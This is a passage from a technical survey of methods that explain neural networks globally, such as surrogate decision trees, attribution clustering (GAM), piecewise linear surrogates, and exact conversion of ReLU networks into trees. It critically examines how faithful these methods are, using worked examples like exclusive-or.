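They admit that they have no measure of the trees' fidelity and don't know how much the details lost in the summary affect the network's predictions. They also have no confidence intervals for the split scores. Fidelity would be easy to measure if each leaf predicted the network's average output for the cases in it. The tree would then be an ordinary surrogate, and anyone could compare its predictions with the network's on new cases.

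### Exclusive-or with exact Shapley values

GIRP's search for splits can fail even when the attributions are exact. The exclusive-or network from the first section is simple enough to compute Shapley values exactly. Each feature contributes +0.25 where the network outputs "yes" and −0.25 where it outputs "no". Any first split leaves each side half "yes" and half "no", so the tested feature's average contribution is zero on both sides and G is zero. GIRP therefore has no basis for choosing a first split, and neither does a tree that uses Gini impurity.

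A finite sample doesn't help GIRP much. Suppose it has 1,000 points and each side of a cut must contain at least 20. The scores then depend on chance, and chance differences are largest when one group is small. The standard error of the difference is about 0.06 for a strip of 20 points along an edge, compared with 0.016 for an even split, so the first cut will probably separate a strip. If the strip is at the low end of x1, the true score for cutting the remaining points at x2 = 0.5 is still only 0.01, so the next cut will probably separate another strip.

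Yang and colleagues argue that their tree can represent interactions because each split applies only within its own branch. This is true once the earlier cuts are in the right place. If we forced the first cut to be at x1 = 0.5, cutting either half at x2 = 0.5 would score 0.5, the highest possible value here. But GIRP's scoring does not favor that first cut.

### Grouping attributions by their rankings

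Another approach is to group the attributions instead of splitting on the inputs. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) do this with Global Attribution Mapping (GAM) in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*. They argue, without an experiment to support it, that surrogate trees and rules such as Frosst and Hinton's soft tree, decision sets and GIRP can miss interactions between features that a network has learned. Exclusive-or suggests that they are partly right, since a two-level tree represents the interaction perfectly but a greedy search can fail to find it.

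GAM takes the absolute value of every contribution and divides by the total, so that each case has a list of shares that add up to 1. It then measures the distance between every two cases. If a_i and b_i are the shares of feature i in two cases, one of its distances, based on Kendall's tau, is

$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \, I_{ij}, \qquad w_i = a_i b_i,$$

where I_ij is 1 if the two cases rank features i and j in opposite orders and 0 otherwise. The aim is to penalise disagreements about important features more heavily.

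The formula can give similar shares a larger distance than very different ones. With two features, the shares (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are nearly identical, yet their distance is about 0.062. The distance between (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) is only 0.003. This happens because a feature's weight is the product of its two shares, so a feature that is important in one case and negligible in the other gets a low weight. GAM's other distance, based on Spearman's rank correlation, uses the same products and has the same fault.

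Ibrahim and colleagues state that the Kendall distance is a proper metric, but the printed formula violates the triangle inequality. The formula gives a distance of zero between (0.93, 0.07) and (0.51, 0.49), because their order is the same, and a distance of 0.016 between (0.93, 0.07) and (0.49, 0.51). The nearly identical pairs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) should therefore be at most 0.016 apart, but the formula gives 0.062.

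GAM then uses these distances to cluster the cases around medoids. A medoid is the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the other members, so it is the attribution of one real case. GAM starts from K random medoids, assigns every case to the nearest one, picks a new medoid in each group, and repeats the last two steps. The global explanation is the K medoids and the sizes of their groups. Users can choose K with the silhouette score, which compares distances within groups to distances between them.

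### What the synthetic test measures

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on made-up data with two features, A and B. In half of the cases, both features lie between 0 and 2, and only A determines the class. In the other half, both lie between 3 and 5, and only B does. A small network learned this with 99% accuracy. GAM then used LIME to explain 2,000 test cases and found two groups:

| | Share of A | Share of B | Cases |
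|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 953 |
| Group 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1,047 |

The sizes are close to the expected 1,000 each. In a version where A determined the class in 75% of cases, GAM put 1,436 cases in the first group, compared with an expected 1,500. These totals don't show how many cases GAM grouped correctly, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

With only two features, the test is more informative about LIME than about GAM. Two cases are at distance zero if LIME ranks the same feature first in both, so the best clustering counts how often LIME put A ahead of B. The data also don't support the complaint about trees. A greedy tree needs only three splits to classify these cases perfectly, and it shows where the two kinds of case lie and which values go with which class.

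GAM's medoids can't show which values go with which class, because GAM discards the signs. Someone who got a loan because of a high income and someone who was refused one because of a low income can end up in the same group, with the same share for income. For the exclusive-or network, GAM finds a single group in which each feature has a share of 0.5. Those shares are correct, but they don't show that the effect of x1 reverses when x2 changes, which is the kind of interaction that the GAM paper criticizes surrogates for missing. Keeping the signs wouldn't help here, because it would produce one group with two positive contributions and another with two negative ones, which only separates the "yes" answers from the "no" answers.

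Ibrahim and colleagues used GAM on real data to explain a network that classifies mushrooms as poisonous or not. They compared GAM's most important features with those of a boosted tree model trained on the same data, and on average seven of the top ten matched. The data have 23 features, so two random lists of ten would share about four. The agreement is better than chance but modest, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that two equally good models can learn different interactions.

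The user studies of GAM show little about fidelity. In one, 55 people looked at a bar chart of GAM's results for a credit network and removed the three least important of ten features, which were the noise features in 94% of cases. They only had to find the three shortest bars to do this. In the other study, 55 credit modellers split almost evenly between preferring GAM, preferring the representative explanations of Ribeiro and colleagues, and having no preference.

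### A linear model in each region

GAM's groups can't predict what the network will do with a new case, so explaining that case requires a separate method. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) warns that separate local and global explanations may be inconsistent with each other. A piecewise linear surrogate avoids this inconsistency by dividing the input space into regions and fitting a linear model in each. All the regions together are the global explanation, and the coefficients in one region are the local explanation for every case there.

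Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, build such a surrogate from the network's outputs, without attributions. Their algorithm needs a fixed range for each feature and works as follows:

1. Spread points evenly over the whole input space and query the network at each.
2. Fit one linear model to all the outputs.
3. If R² is 0.95 or less and there are enough points, cut the region in two with an axis-aligned split.
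4. Fit a linear model to each part and repeat.

To find a cut, GLEAMS puts the points in order of one feature and adds up the linear model's errors, each multiplied by the point's features:

$$B(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor nt \rfloor} \frac{(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,\tilde{x}_i}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here y_i is the network's output, ŷ_i is the linear model's, σ² is the average squared error, and x̃_i is the list of features with a 1 in front. If a single linear model fits the whole region, the errors cancel out and the sum stays near zero. If a feature's effect changes partway through the region, the sum moves away from zero up to that point and then back toward it. GLEAMS tries every feature and cuts where the sum is furthest from zero.

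With this score, GLEAMS can split exclusive-or correctly. The best linear fit to the whole square is a constant 0.5. When the points are sorted by x1, the errors up to x1 = 0.5 are +0.5 where x2 is high and −0.5 where it is low, so the running sum of error times x2 grows. Beyond 0.5 the signs reverse and the sum falls back to zero. GLEAMS therefore cuts first at 0.5, where the sum is largest, then cuts each half at 0.5 on the other feature, which leaves four regions that it fits perfectly. GLEAMS also searches greedily, so greedy search alone doesn't explain why the other trees fail. Their scores compare average outputs or average contributions, while the GLEAMS score responds when the effect of x2 changes with x1.

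Visani and colleagues tested GLEAMS on a network with two hidden layers. They measured the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the network's sensitivity to each feature. Sensitivity is how far the output moves when that feature alone varies, either within the case's region or over the feature's whole range.

| | LIME | Shapley values | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, within the region | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
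| Wine, whole range | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| House sales, within the region | 0.63 | 0.82 | −0.19 |
| House sales, whole range | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Parkinson's disease, within the region | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Parkinson's disease, whole range | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Visani and colleagues describe GLEAMS as on par with the best existing methods, but for the neural network this is true only on the wine data. On the other two datasets, its coefficients are almost useless for identifying which features matter within a region, which is where they should work best. They attribute this to the larger number of features and say that more query points would probably help.

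More points may not help enough. The number of points is given as 15, which presumably means 2¹⁵, or 32,768. With fifteen features, that is one point for every combination of "high" and "low", and most of these combinations may be unlike any real case, as in the credit-card example of Marton and colleagues.

A high R² can also mislead because the minimum number of points in a region is only one more than the number of features (or 20, if that is smaller), and a linear model fits that many points perfectly whatever the network does between them. Visani and colleagues report the surrogate's own fit only for toy functions.

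GLEAMS ranks features for the whole network by the average size of their coefficients, weighted by the volume of each region, so the ranking can also change with the units unless the features are on a common scale. For example, the coefficient for a house's area is about eleven times as large in square metres as in square feet.

### Regions defined by the network's own output

Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar (2018), in *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations*, use dynamic programming instead of greedy search to find the best partition of a certain form. They divide the range of the model's output into intervals, optionally cluster the cases in each interval by their features, and fit a linear model to each group. They prove that, with enough data and without the clustering step, the result is close to the best partition of this form.

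In their experiments the models were random forests. On Boston house prices, four output intervals gave a mean squared difference of 3.40 from the forest's predictions, compared with 21.17 for a tree with four leaves. But a reader has to run the forest to find a house's interval, which already reveals much of the forest's prediction. Four clusters of similar houses, without output intervals, are a fairer comparison. They gave 8.80, still much better than the tree, although each cluster has a linear model while each leaf has only a single number.

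### Keeping a few local models out of hundreds

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, start from hundreds of local explanations and keep a few of them, called proxies. Each explanation must be a model that can make predictions for other cases, as LIME's linear models can. The method applies every explanation to every case and records its loss, meaning how far its prediction is from the network's. For a set S of proxies, the average loss is

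$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{i \in S} \ell\big(g_i(x_j),\, h(x_j)\big),$$

where g_i is a proxy, h is the network and ℓ measures the difference. Coverage is the share of cases for which at least one proxy comes within a set tolerance. Users can optimise the loss, the coverage or a mixture of the two.

The algorithm adds one proxy at a time, always the one that improves the score most. Suppose explanation A fits cases 1 to 4, B fits 1, 2 and 5, and C fits 3, 4 and 6. The algorithm picks A first, so adding a second proxy covers only five of the six cases, while B and C together would cover all six. The algorithm is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible improvement. In a test with 100 LIME explanations and five proxies on four datasets, its coverage was 97% to 99% of the optimum, but its training loss was 1.25 to 2.08 times the lowest possible.

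Seppäläinen and colleagues used twelve datasets, four of them with neural networks. They found that five proxies often matched the network on new cases as closely as the full set of 500 local explanations did, and sometimes more closely. The result held when they varied the tolerance and the balance between loss and coverage.

This shows that most of the 500 explanations were redundant, but not necessarily that the five describe the network well. On the Adult data, the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A single linear model for everyone matched this network better on new cases than the full sets of local explanations did, even though it came within the tolerance for only about 60% of cases. A new case has no explanation of its own, so it gets the one assigned to the most similar training case, which can be very inaccurate for the new case.

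Coverage is even easier to achieve, because it is calculated using whichever proxy comes closest to the network's answer in each case. Five constant models, predicting 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, have full coverage without using any features, because every probability is within 0.1 of one of their predictions. The loss on new cases is the better test, because the proxy there is chosen without using the network's answer.

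The proxies also lack readable regions. A tree's tests show which leaf applies to a case, but to find the proxy that applies, a reader has to search the training data for the most similar case. Seppäläinen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, and suggest arranging the cases on a map so that each proxy covers a continuous area.

### Merging local rules

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) merges local rules instead of selecting among local models. The algorithm repeatedly takes two similar sets of rules and tries to combine them. It joins rules with the same outcome, so "age 15 to 20" and "age 25 to 40" become "age 15 to 40". The new rule also covers ages 20 to 25, which neither local rule did. If the outcomes differ, the algorithm keeps one rule and removes the overlap from the other, so "age 30 to 40" stays as it is and "age 20 to 35" shrinks to "age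 20 to 30". GLocalX accepts a merger only if the new set has a better balance of fidelity and simplicity, and it filters out the weaker rules at the end.

Setzu reports tests on four datasets, with neural networks among the black boxes:

| | Fidelity (%) | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All local rules together | 76.8 | 2,660.2 | 4.14 |
| GLocalX | 85.1 | 8.5 | 4.28 |
| Pruned decision tree | 85.5 | 29.1 | 2.64 |
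| Unpruned decision tree | 87.5 | 1,036.5 | 6.60 |

GLocalX and the pruned tree are about equally faithful, but GLocalX needs only roughly half as many conditions in total. Since the trees were fitted directly to the black boxes' outputs, the comparison provides no evidence that starting from local explanations makes a global model more faithful.

### Errors in the local explanations

Together, the local rules have the lowest fidelity in the table, although the local method built each one to explain a real prediction. A rule can be right about that prediction and wrong about other cases that satisfy its conditions. Attributions can be wrong even about the prediction they are meant to explain. In Hall's test, LIME gave its largest attribution for one prediction to a feature that was pure noise.

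Averaging reduces some of these errors. If GIRP averages over 100 cases with independent errors, the random error falls to a tenth. Errors that all go in the same direction remain, however many cases there are. GAM doesn't average, because a medoid is the attribution of a single case.

In their appendix, Ibrahim and colleagues show that GAM's results can depend heavily on the local method. They repeated the synthetic test with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the case. GAM then put 610 cases in the group for feature A and 1,390 in the group for B. They don't specify whether they used the even or the uneven version of the data, so the expected number for A was either about 1,000 or about 1,500. Either way, roughly 390 or more of the 2,000 cases must have been in the wrong group. The group sizes also changed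 greatly with the choice of baseline, as did the importances from DeepLIFT, another method that needs a baseline.

Ibrahim and colleagues present this as a demonstration that GAM works with any local method. It shows that GAM can be run with any local method, but the summary it produced with this one was clearly wrong. They could recognise the mistake only because they had made the data themselves. On real data, the two medoids would have looked just as convincing, with shares of 89% for A and 99% for B.

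Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) note in *CFIRE* that no local method is consistently the best across models and datasets, so their algorithm can choose which one to start from. It then finds combinations of features that are often important together and turns them into global rules. The team reports finding suitable rules for nearly all of the 700 models it tried, on 14 datasets.

The obvious standard for choosing among local explanations is agreement with the network's outputs. ExplainReduce and GLocalX already use it to discard local explanations that predict badly, which is probably why GLocalX is so much more faithful than the rules it starts from. But this standard can't detect the error that motivated the use of local explanations. On the hospital's patients, a local model that uses retirement predicts the network's outputs almost as well as one that uses age, so selecting by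 agreement may keep either. Finding out which local methods make this mistake requires a network whose use of each feature is known, such as one that can be converted exactly into a tree.

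## Converting a network into a tree that computes the same function

The trees in the previous sections approximate a network, but many networks can be converted into a tree exactly. The most common kind of unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is equivalent to a decision tree with oblique splits in which each leaf holds a linear function instead of a fixed answer. Writing out the tree requires no training, and the complete tree matches the network on every possible input.

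### A network with two units

Take a network with two features, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2,$$

where relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. At the corners of the unit square this network computes exclusive-or: it outputs 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 at the other two corners.

For a given input, each unit is either on, with a positive sum, or off. The record of which units are on is the input's activation pattern. Once the pattern is known, the network contains only ordinary sums, because a unit that is on equals its weighted sum and a unit that is off equals zero. Two units allow four patterns:

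| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 |
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1 | (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − x1 − x2 |
| off | on | none | |

The last pattern is impossible because no sum is both at most 0 and greater than 1. The other three give the tree:

```
if x1 + x2 > 0:
    if x1 + x2 > 1:  2 - x1 - x2
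    else:            x1 + x2
else:                0
```

At (0.8, 0.3), the sum is 1.1, so both units are on and the leaf gives 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. The network gives 1.1 − 2 × 0.1, which is also 0.9.

### The general construction

In deeper layers, the test for a unit depends on the branch. Suppose the network has a second layer with the unit h3 = relu(h1 − 2h2 − 0.5). This unit is on when h1 − 2h2 exceeds 0.5, which the tree has to express in terms of the features. If only h1 is on, the condition becomes x1 + x2 > 0.5. If h1 and h2 are both on, it becomes x1 + x2 < 1.5. If both are off, h3 is always off and the branch needs no further test. The tree now has five leaves, although three units allow eight on/off patterns.

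For any number of layers, let W_i be the matrix of weights that leads out of layer i (layer 0 is the input), and let A_i be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer i that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A constant feature equal to 1 takes care of the added constants. Along one branch, the weights that connect the features directly to the sums in layer i + 1 are

$$D_0 = W_0, \qquad D_i = W_i A_i D_{i-1}.$$

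The tree has one level per hidden unit. Each test multiplies the features by the unit's row of D and checks whether the result is positive. After the last hidden layer, D contains the coefficients of the leaf's linear function.

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, give an algorithm, EC-DT, for this conversion. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree, which Aytekin had observed the year before. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extend the construction to convolutional networks, where each unit is still a weighted sum, and to recurrent networks, where each unit needs a level for every time step. A network whose hidden units have a curved response, such as a sigmoid, has no exact tree of this kind. Approximating the curve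 with straight segments gives a tree that only approximates the network.

### How fast the tree grows

A network with n hidden ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, and the tree may need a leaf for each. Twelve units can produce up to 4,096 leaves, and 96 units up to about 8 × 10²⁸. If each unit's activation function has five linear pieces instead of two, twelve units can produce up to about 244 million leaves.

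Many of these patterns may be impossible. With two features, each unit in the first layer splits the plane along a straight line, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, so twelve units in one layer give at most 79 leaves. A path is impossible if no input satisfies all the linear inequalities tested along it, which linear programming can check.

This saving depends on having few features. With twelve features, each of the twelve units can depend on a different one, and then all 4,096 patterns occur. Even a single 3-by-3 filter moved across an MNIST image amounts to 676 units that take 784 pixels as input, which allows 2⁶⁷⁶ patterns.

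### RENTT

Monke and her colleagues present RENTT, an algorithm that records the activation pattern of every example in a dataset, layer by layer, and adds a node to the tree only if at least one example reaches it. A thousand examples can therefore produce at most a thousand leaves, however many patterns the network allows.

Monke and colleagues compared the running time and memory use of RENTT and EC-DT on three datasets, the largest with 1,728 examples. Running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units raised to the power 1.3 to 1.5 for RENTT and 19 for EC-DT. For memory use, the powers were 1.7 to 1.9 for RENTT and about 8.7 for EC-DT. If these trends continued to 10,000 hidden units, RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and use 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while EC-DT would take more than 10⁴⁹ years.

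The figures for 10,000 units are projections, and the largest network in the paper's tables has 96 hidden units. RENTT's slow growth also results from the limit on branches, since each additional unit adds at most one node per example. The comparison therefore shows that converting the part of a network that a small dataset uses takes few resources, but it provides little evidence about converting a whole network.

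Some of the resulting trees were:

| Task | Hidden units | Examples | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one feature | 12 | not given | 39 |
| Californian house prices | 12 | 20,640 | 159 |
| Car evaluation | 12 | 1,728 | 398 |
| Forest cover type | 96 | 581,012 | 7,638,684 |

Each tree was exactly as accurate as its network. Computing the absolute value of a number takes only one test and two leaves, so the 39 nodes reflect the number of units in the network more than the difficulty of the task.

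In the forest tree, every node leads to at least one node on the next level, so no level is smaller than the one above it. With nearly 100 levels and 7.6 million nodes, the tree must have more than 70,000 leaves, with at most about eight examples per leaf on average. A RENTT tree is exact on the data used to build it but incomplete elsewhere. A new plot of forest may well have an activation pattern that none of the examples had, and then the tree has no path for it. Monke and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Only someone who still has the network can add the missing branch later. Removing only the impossible patterns instead would keep the tree exact everywhere but take far more time and memory.

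### Feature importance from the leaves

Monke and colleagues concede that their trees are too complex to understand, and summarise them by feature importance. The score at a leaf is a constant, called the intercept, plus a weighted sum of the features. They call each feature's weight its effect, and the weight times the feature's value its contribution. In the two-unit network, the input (0.8, 0.3) reaches the leaf with score 2 − x1 − x2. Both effects are −1, the contributions are −0.8 and −0.3, and the intercept is 2.

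For a region, RENTT averages the absolute contributions of the examples in that leaf and reports the sign separately. For the whole model, it averages over the R regions:

$$\text{importance}_j = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{m=1}^{R} \frac{1}{n_m} \sum_{x \in m} |w_{mj}\, x_j|,$$

where n_m is the number of examples in region m and w_mj is the weight of feature j there. Every region counts equally, however few examples it holds. Suppose income contributes nothing for 990 applicants in one region and contributes 1 for each of the ten applicants in another. Its importance for the whole model is 0.5, although its average contribution per applicant is 0.01.

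The weights at a leaf are the gradient of the network's score, which any software for training networks can compute directly, so finding the importance of each feature for a single input does not require a tree.

### LIME and Shapley values against the leaves

Monke and colleagues treat the leaf contributions as the ground truth and use them to test other methods, including LIME, SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's method of estimating Shapley values) and a related method, BreakDown. Relative to the typical size of the values, these three methods differed from the leaf contributions by an average of 153% to 549% on tasks with a numerical output and 1,696% to 10,379% on classification tasks. Monke and colleagues conclude that the common methods systematically fail to capture the true importance of features.

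These percentages mostly can't support that conclusion, because the methods measure different things. On the absolute-value task, SHAP's values had the right shape but were shifted by a constant 0.5, because SHAP measures from the average output and the leaf contribution measures from zero. LIME did worse, with flat stretches that depended on its settings. Monke and colleagues say that such shifts caused most of the differences on their simple test functions, but they didn't correct for them because they consider the intercept part of each explanation. In classification, the scales probably differ too, since the leaves give scores before the network converts them into probabilities, while LIME and SHAP usually explain the probabilities.

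In the two-unit network, the Shapley values and the leaf contributions are both correct but have opposite signs. At (0.8, 0.3), the network outputs 0.9. If inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, the exact Shapley values at that point are +0.09 and +0.14, which add to the average output of 0.67 to give 0.9. The leaf contributions are −0.8 and −0.3, which add to the leaf's intercept of 2 to give the same output. That intercept is the value the leaf's function would give at (0, 0), where the network actually outputs 0.

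A leaf contribution can also be plainly misleading. Suppose a network predicts risk from retirement alone, coded as r = 0 or r = 1, by computing

$$2\,\mathrm{relu}(r - 0.25) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(r - 0.75).$$

The output is 0 for people who are working and 1 for people who are retired. For a retired person, both units are on, r cancels out, and the leaf's function is the constant 1. Retirement therefore gets a contribution of zero, although it is the only input the network uses. This happens because the leaf's function describes the effect of small changes in r around 1, but r can only be 0 or 1. If half the people are retired, the Shapley value is 0.5, which is a much better answer.

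Monke and colleagues also applied each explanation method to a network and to its tree. Since the two compute the same function, the explanations should match. LIME's and SHAP's explanations differed by 2% to 58% on numerical tasks and by 14% to 277% on classification. Monke and colleagues see this as a failure of the methods, but both methods use only a model's outputs, so the differences must come from sampling noise or the set-up of the test. BreakDown's results suggest the set-up is responsible, because its explanations differed by more than 200% on the Iris, wine and car data, which have three or four classes, and by almost nothing on a diabetes dataset with two. The tests may have handled the outputs for several classes differently in the network and the tree. The inputs altered by the methods may also have had activation patterns for which the tree has no branch.

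For importance over the whole model, Monke and colleagues compared their method with two based on Shapley values, Shapley Effects and SAGE. One test function was y = 4x1 + x2 + 0.001x3. Shapley Effects rated x1 about 16 times as important as x2. That ratio is correct, because Shapley Effects divide up the variance of the output, and variance grows with the square of the weight. Monke and colleagues count it as a distortion because they take the ratio of the weights, 4, as the true ratio.

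Rankings are more informative because they don't depend on the scale. Monke and colleagues compared them using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. Both methods matched RENTT's ranking exactly on the linear function and scored at least 0.77 on four of the seven real datasets. Agreement was at most 0.20 on Californian house prices, near zero on the car data and about −0.4 on the forest data. The disagreement on those three datasets could come from RENTT's equal weighting of regions as easily as from a fault in the other methods.

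### An exact tree that nobody can read

The obvious objection to exact conversion is that it replaces one unreadable object with another. The forest network has 5,831 weights and constants. Its tree has 7.6 million nodes, and each test needs 54 weights and a constant, for a total of more than 400 million numbers. At least 85% of the nodes are tests that send every example the same way, because 581,012 examples can reach at most that many leaves. Deleting these tests wouldn't change the output for any example, but tens of thousands of tests would remain.

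The network is a shorter way to write the function than the tree. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use this in the opposite direction, to represent trees as networks. They design networks whose gradients represent the answers of an oblique tree, and show that M units are enough for a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Twenty units can represent a tree with about a million leaves because the branches share weights, which the written-out tree repeats in every branch.

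A reader could look only at the leaf that a given case reaches and ignore the rest of the tree. The leaf's function is exact, unlike the approximate linear models in the regions of GLEAMS. But in the forest example, it applies to only about eight examples or fewer on average, so it is a local explanation.

The objection seems right when a person reads the tree, but it does not apply when a computer processes it. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a network that chooses among a few actions into an equivalent tree, and uses the tree to verify the controller while the network stays in operation. To verify the controller is to prove that a whole range of starting states leads to acceptable behaviour, which no number of test runs can do.

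Their algorithm splits on whether a unit is on only if some of the inputs that reach the node turn it on and others leave it off. Once it is known which units are on, the algorithm compares the scores of different actions, again only where the comparison can go either way. Each leaf then holds a single action. They call the result a soft decision tree, but the splits are hard because each input follows one path. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on a problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill, and twice as fast on cart-pole.

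Chang and colleagues also state that the number of nodes grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. This can hold only if the number of features is fixed. If a network has n units and n features, and each unit reads a different feature, their rules split on every unit and produce all 2ⁿ branches. The car problem and cart-pole are favourable cases because they have only two and four features, respectively. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) also converts ReLU networks into equivalent oblique trees, to express a controller as a program.

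*Towards formal explainability* (2025), a thesis from Dortmund, develops exact trees as a general tool for analysing networks, including their fairness and robustness. It builds the trees by composing functions, which makes the method modular, and removes paths that no input can follow. Two-dimensional slices through the input space show where the network's decisions change.

An exact tree can answer fairness questions that a surrogate with 95% fidelity can't. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether retirement alone can ever change its network's prediction. For each pair of leaves, linear programming can search for a person who would reach one leaf if working and the other if retired, with different outputs. If no such person exists for any pair, the network ignores retirement, and any explanation that attributes an effect to it is wrong. This test is a sounder standard for LIME and Shapley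 values than the leaf contributions are, because it doesn't depend on a starting value. However, the test needs the complete tree, and a RENTT tree has no branches for combinations that are missing from the data. The tree must also be small enough to check every pair of leaves, because the number of pairs grows from about 5,000 for 100 leaves to about 2.4 billion for 70,000.

### Sparse trees over a network's internal features

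A readable tree has to give up exact equivalence with the network, but it can still use the network's internal features. In an image network, the early layers turn pixels into features, and the last layers turn those features into a class. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022) keep the early layers and replace the last ones with a tree fitted to imitate them. The network has already shaped the features to separate the classes, so this tree has an easier task than one that starts from pixels.

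Each test is a weighted sum of features in which most weights are zero. An algorithm called Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO) trains the tree by minimising

$$\sum_{n} \mathcal{L}\big(y_n, T(x_n)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \|w_i\|_1,$$

where the first sum is the tree's classification loss and the second adds up the absolute values of the weights in all the tests. A larger λ gives a smaller tree with shorter tests.

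TAO starts with a complete tree of a chosen depth and random weights, and improves one level at a time while keeping the others fixed. It labels each case that reaches a test "left" or "right", depending on which branch would currently give the lower loss. It then fits a logistic regression to these labels, with a penalty on the weights. Each leaf predicts the majority class of the cases that reach it. If all the weights in a test fall to zero, the test sends every case the same way and TAO removes it. Unlike greedy methods, TAO revisits earlier splits after the ones below them have changed.

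Hada and colleagues used this on a small network for MNIST digits and a large one for ImageNet photographs, and report that the trees imitated the replaced layers faithfully. They also tested the trees by changing the network. They used the weights in a tree to work out which internal features to block so that the network would give every image the same class, or never give a certain class, and the network behaved as intended. This is better evidence than high fidelity alone, because a tree that matched the network for the wrong reasons, like the one that tests for retirement instead of age, would be a poor guide to which features to block.

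The drawback is that the tree's tests use unnamed internal features, so a reader learns which features lead to the class "3" but not which strokes in the image produce those features.

### When a network already computes a small tree

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studies how quickly an algorithm can recover a small decision tree from a network that has in effect learned one. Each test in the tree checks a single yes-or-no feature. If the algorithm can only query the network, the problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast method probably doesn't exist. Boix-Adserà avoids this difficulty by looking at the activations of the network's units.

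His method assumes that the tree's intermediate steps are linearly encoded. An intermediate step is the set of conditions on a path from the root to any node, such as "smoker and not over 50". Let φ(x) be the list of all the network's activations for input x, and let AND_S(x) be 1 if x meets every condition in S and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that for every step S in the tree there is a list of weights w_S, of limited size, with

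$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \mathrm{AND}_S(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

The algorithm builds sets of conditions, starting with the empty set and adding one condition at a time. For each candidate set, it fits a linear model to the activations to test whether they encode it. It extends the sets that pass and drops the others. Boix-Adserà proves that only a limited number can pass, because activations and weights of limited size can't encode too many different sets. The algorithm then uses dynamic programming to assemble the sets that passed into the tree that agrees best with the network.

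If all combinations of features are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and the other quantities involved. For other distributions, it is exponential in the depth of the tree, so the method is fast only for shallow trees.

This search doesn't need the first split to have any gain, so it can recover exclusive-or, where a greedy tree fails, as long as the network encodes x1 by itself. The two-unit network at the start of this section doesn't. It computes exclusive-or perfectly on inputs of 0 and 1, as would a tree with four leaves, but both of its units depend only on x1 + x2. Their activations are therefore the same at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no weighted sum of them can equal x1. A network can thus compute the same function as a small tree without computing the tree's individual splits.

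To see whether trained networks meet the assumption, Boix-Adserà generated random trees with two to five levels over 100 features. He trained a five-layer network on 100,000 examples from each tree, or a million for the deepest trees, and ran a practical version of the algorithm that keeps a fixed number of sets at each level. When it kept the most sets per level, the algorithm recovered all fifteen trees with two to four levels. For the five trees with five levels, it extracted four with 100% accuracy and one with 97%, after checking about 0.02% of the possible sets. When it kept only ten sets per level, accuracy on the deepest trees fell to between 69% and 81%.

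These results support the assumption for networks trained on data that a small tree generated. Boix-Adserà notes that networks also learn functions that no small tree represents, and he left experiments on realistic data to later work. His theory also suggests that the usual situation, where no small tree matches the network, is much harder. If a perfect match exists, the number of examples needed to find a good tree doesn't depend on how many trees there are to choose from. About 300 examples, up to a constant factor, are enough for 99% agreement with 95% confidence, although the search may take very long. If the goal is only the best available approximation, no finite number of examples is enough for some classes of models.

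## Why a good global fit can misdescribe a single prediction

A complete exact tree gives the network's output for every input. A surrogate small enough to read nearly always disagrees with the network somewhere, and its fidelity is only an average over many inputs. Suppose a bank has a surrogate tree with 95% fidelity, and an applicant whom the network refused asks why. The bank follows the applicant's path through the tree and reads out the tests along it. This explanation can be wrong in three ways:

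- The tree approves the applicant, so its path can't explain the refusal.
- The tree also refuses the applicant, but because of features that made no difference to the network's answer.
- The tree refuses the applicant because of the right features, but it is wrong about what would change the network's answer, such as how much more the applicant would have to earn.

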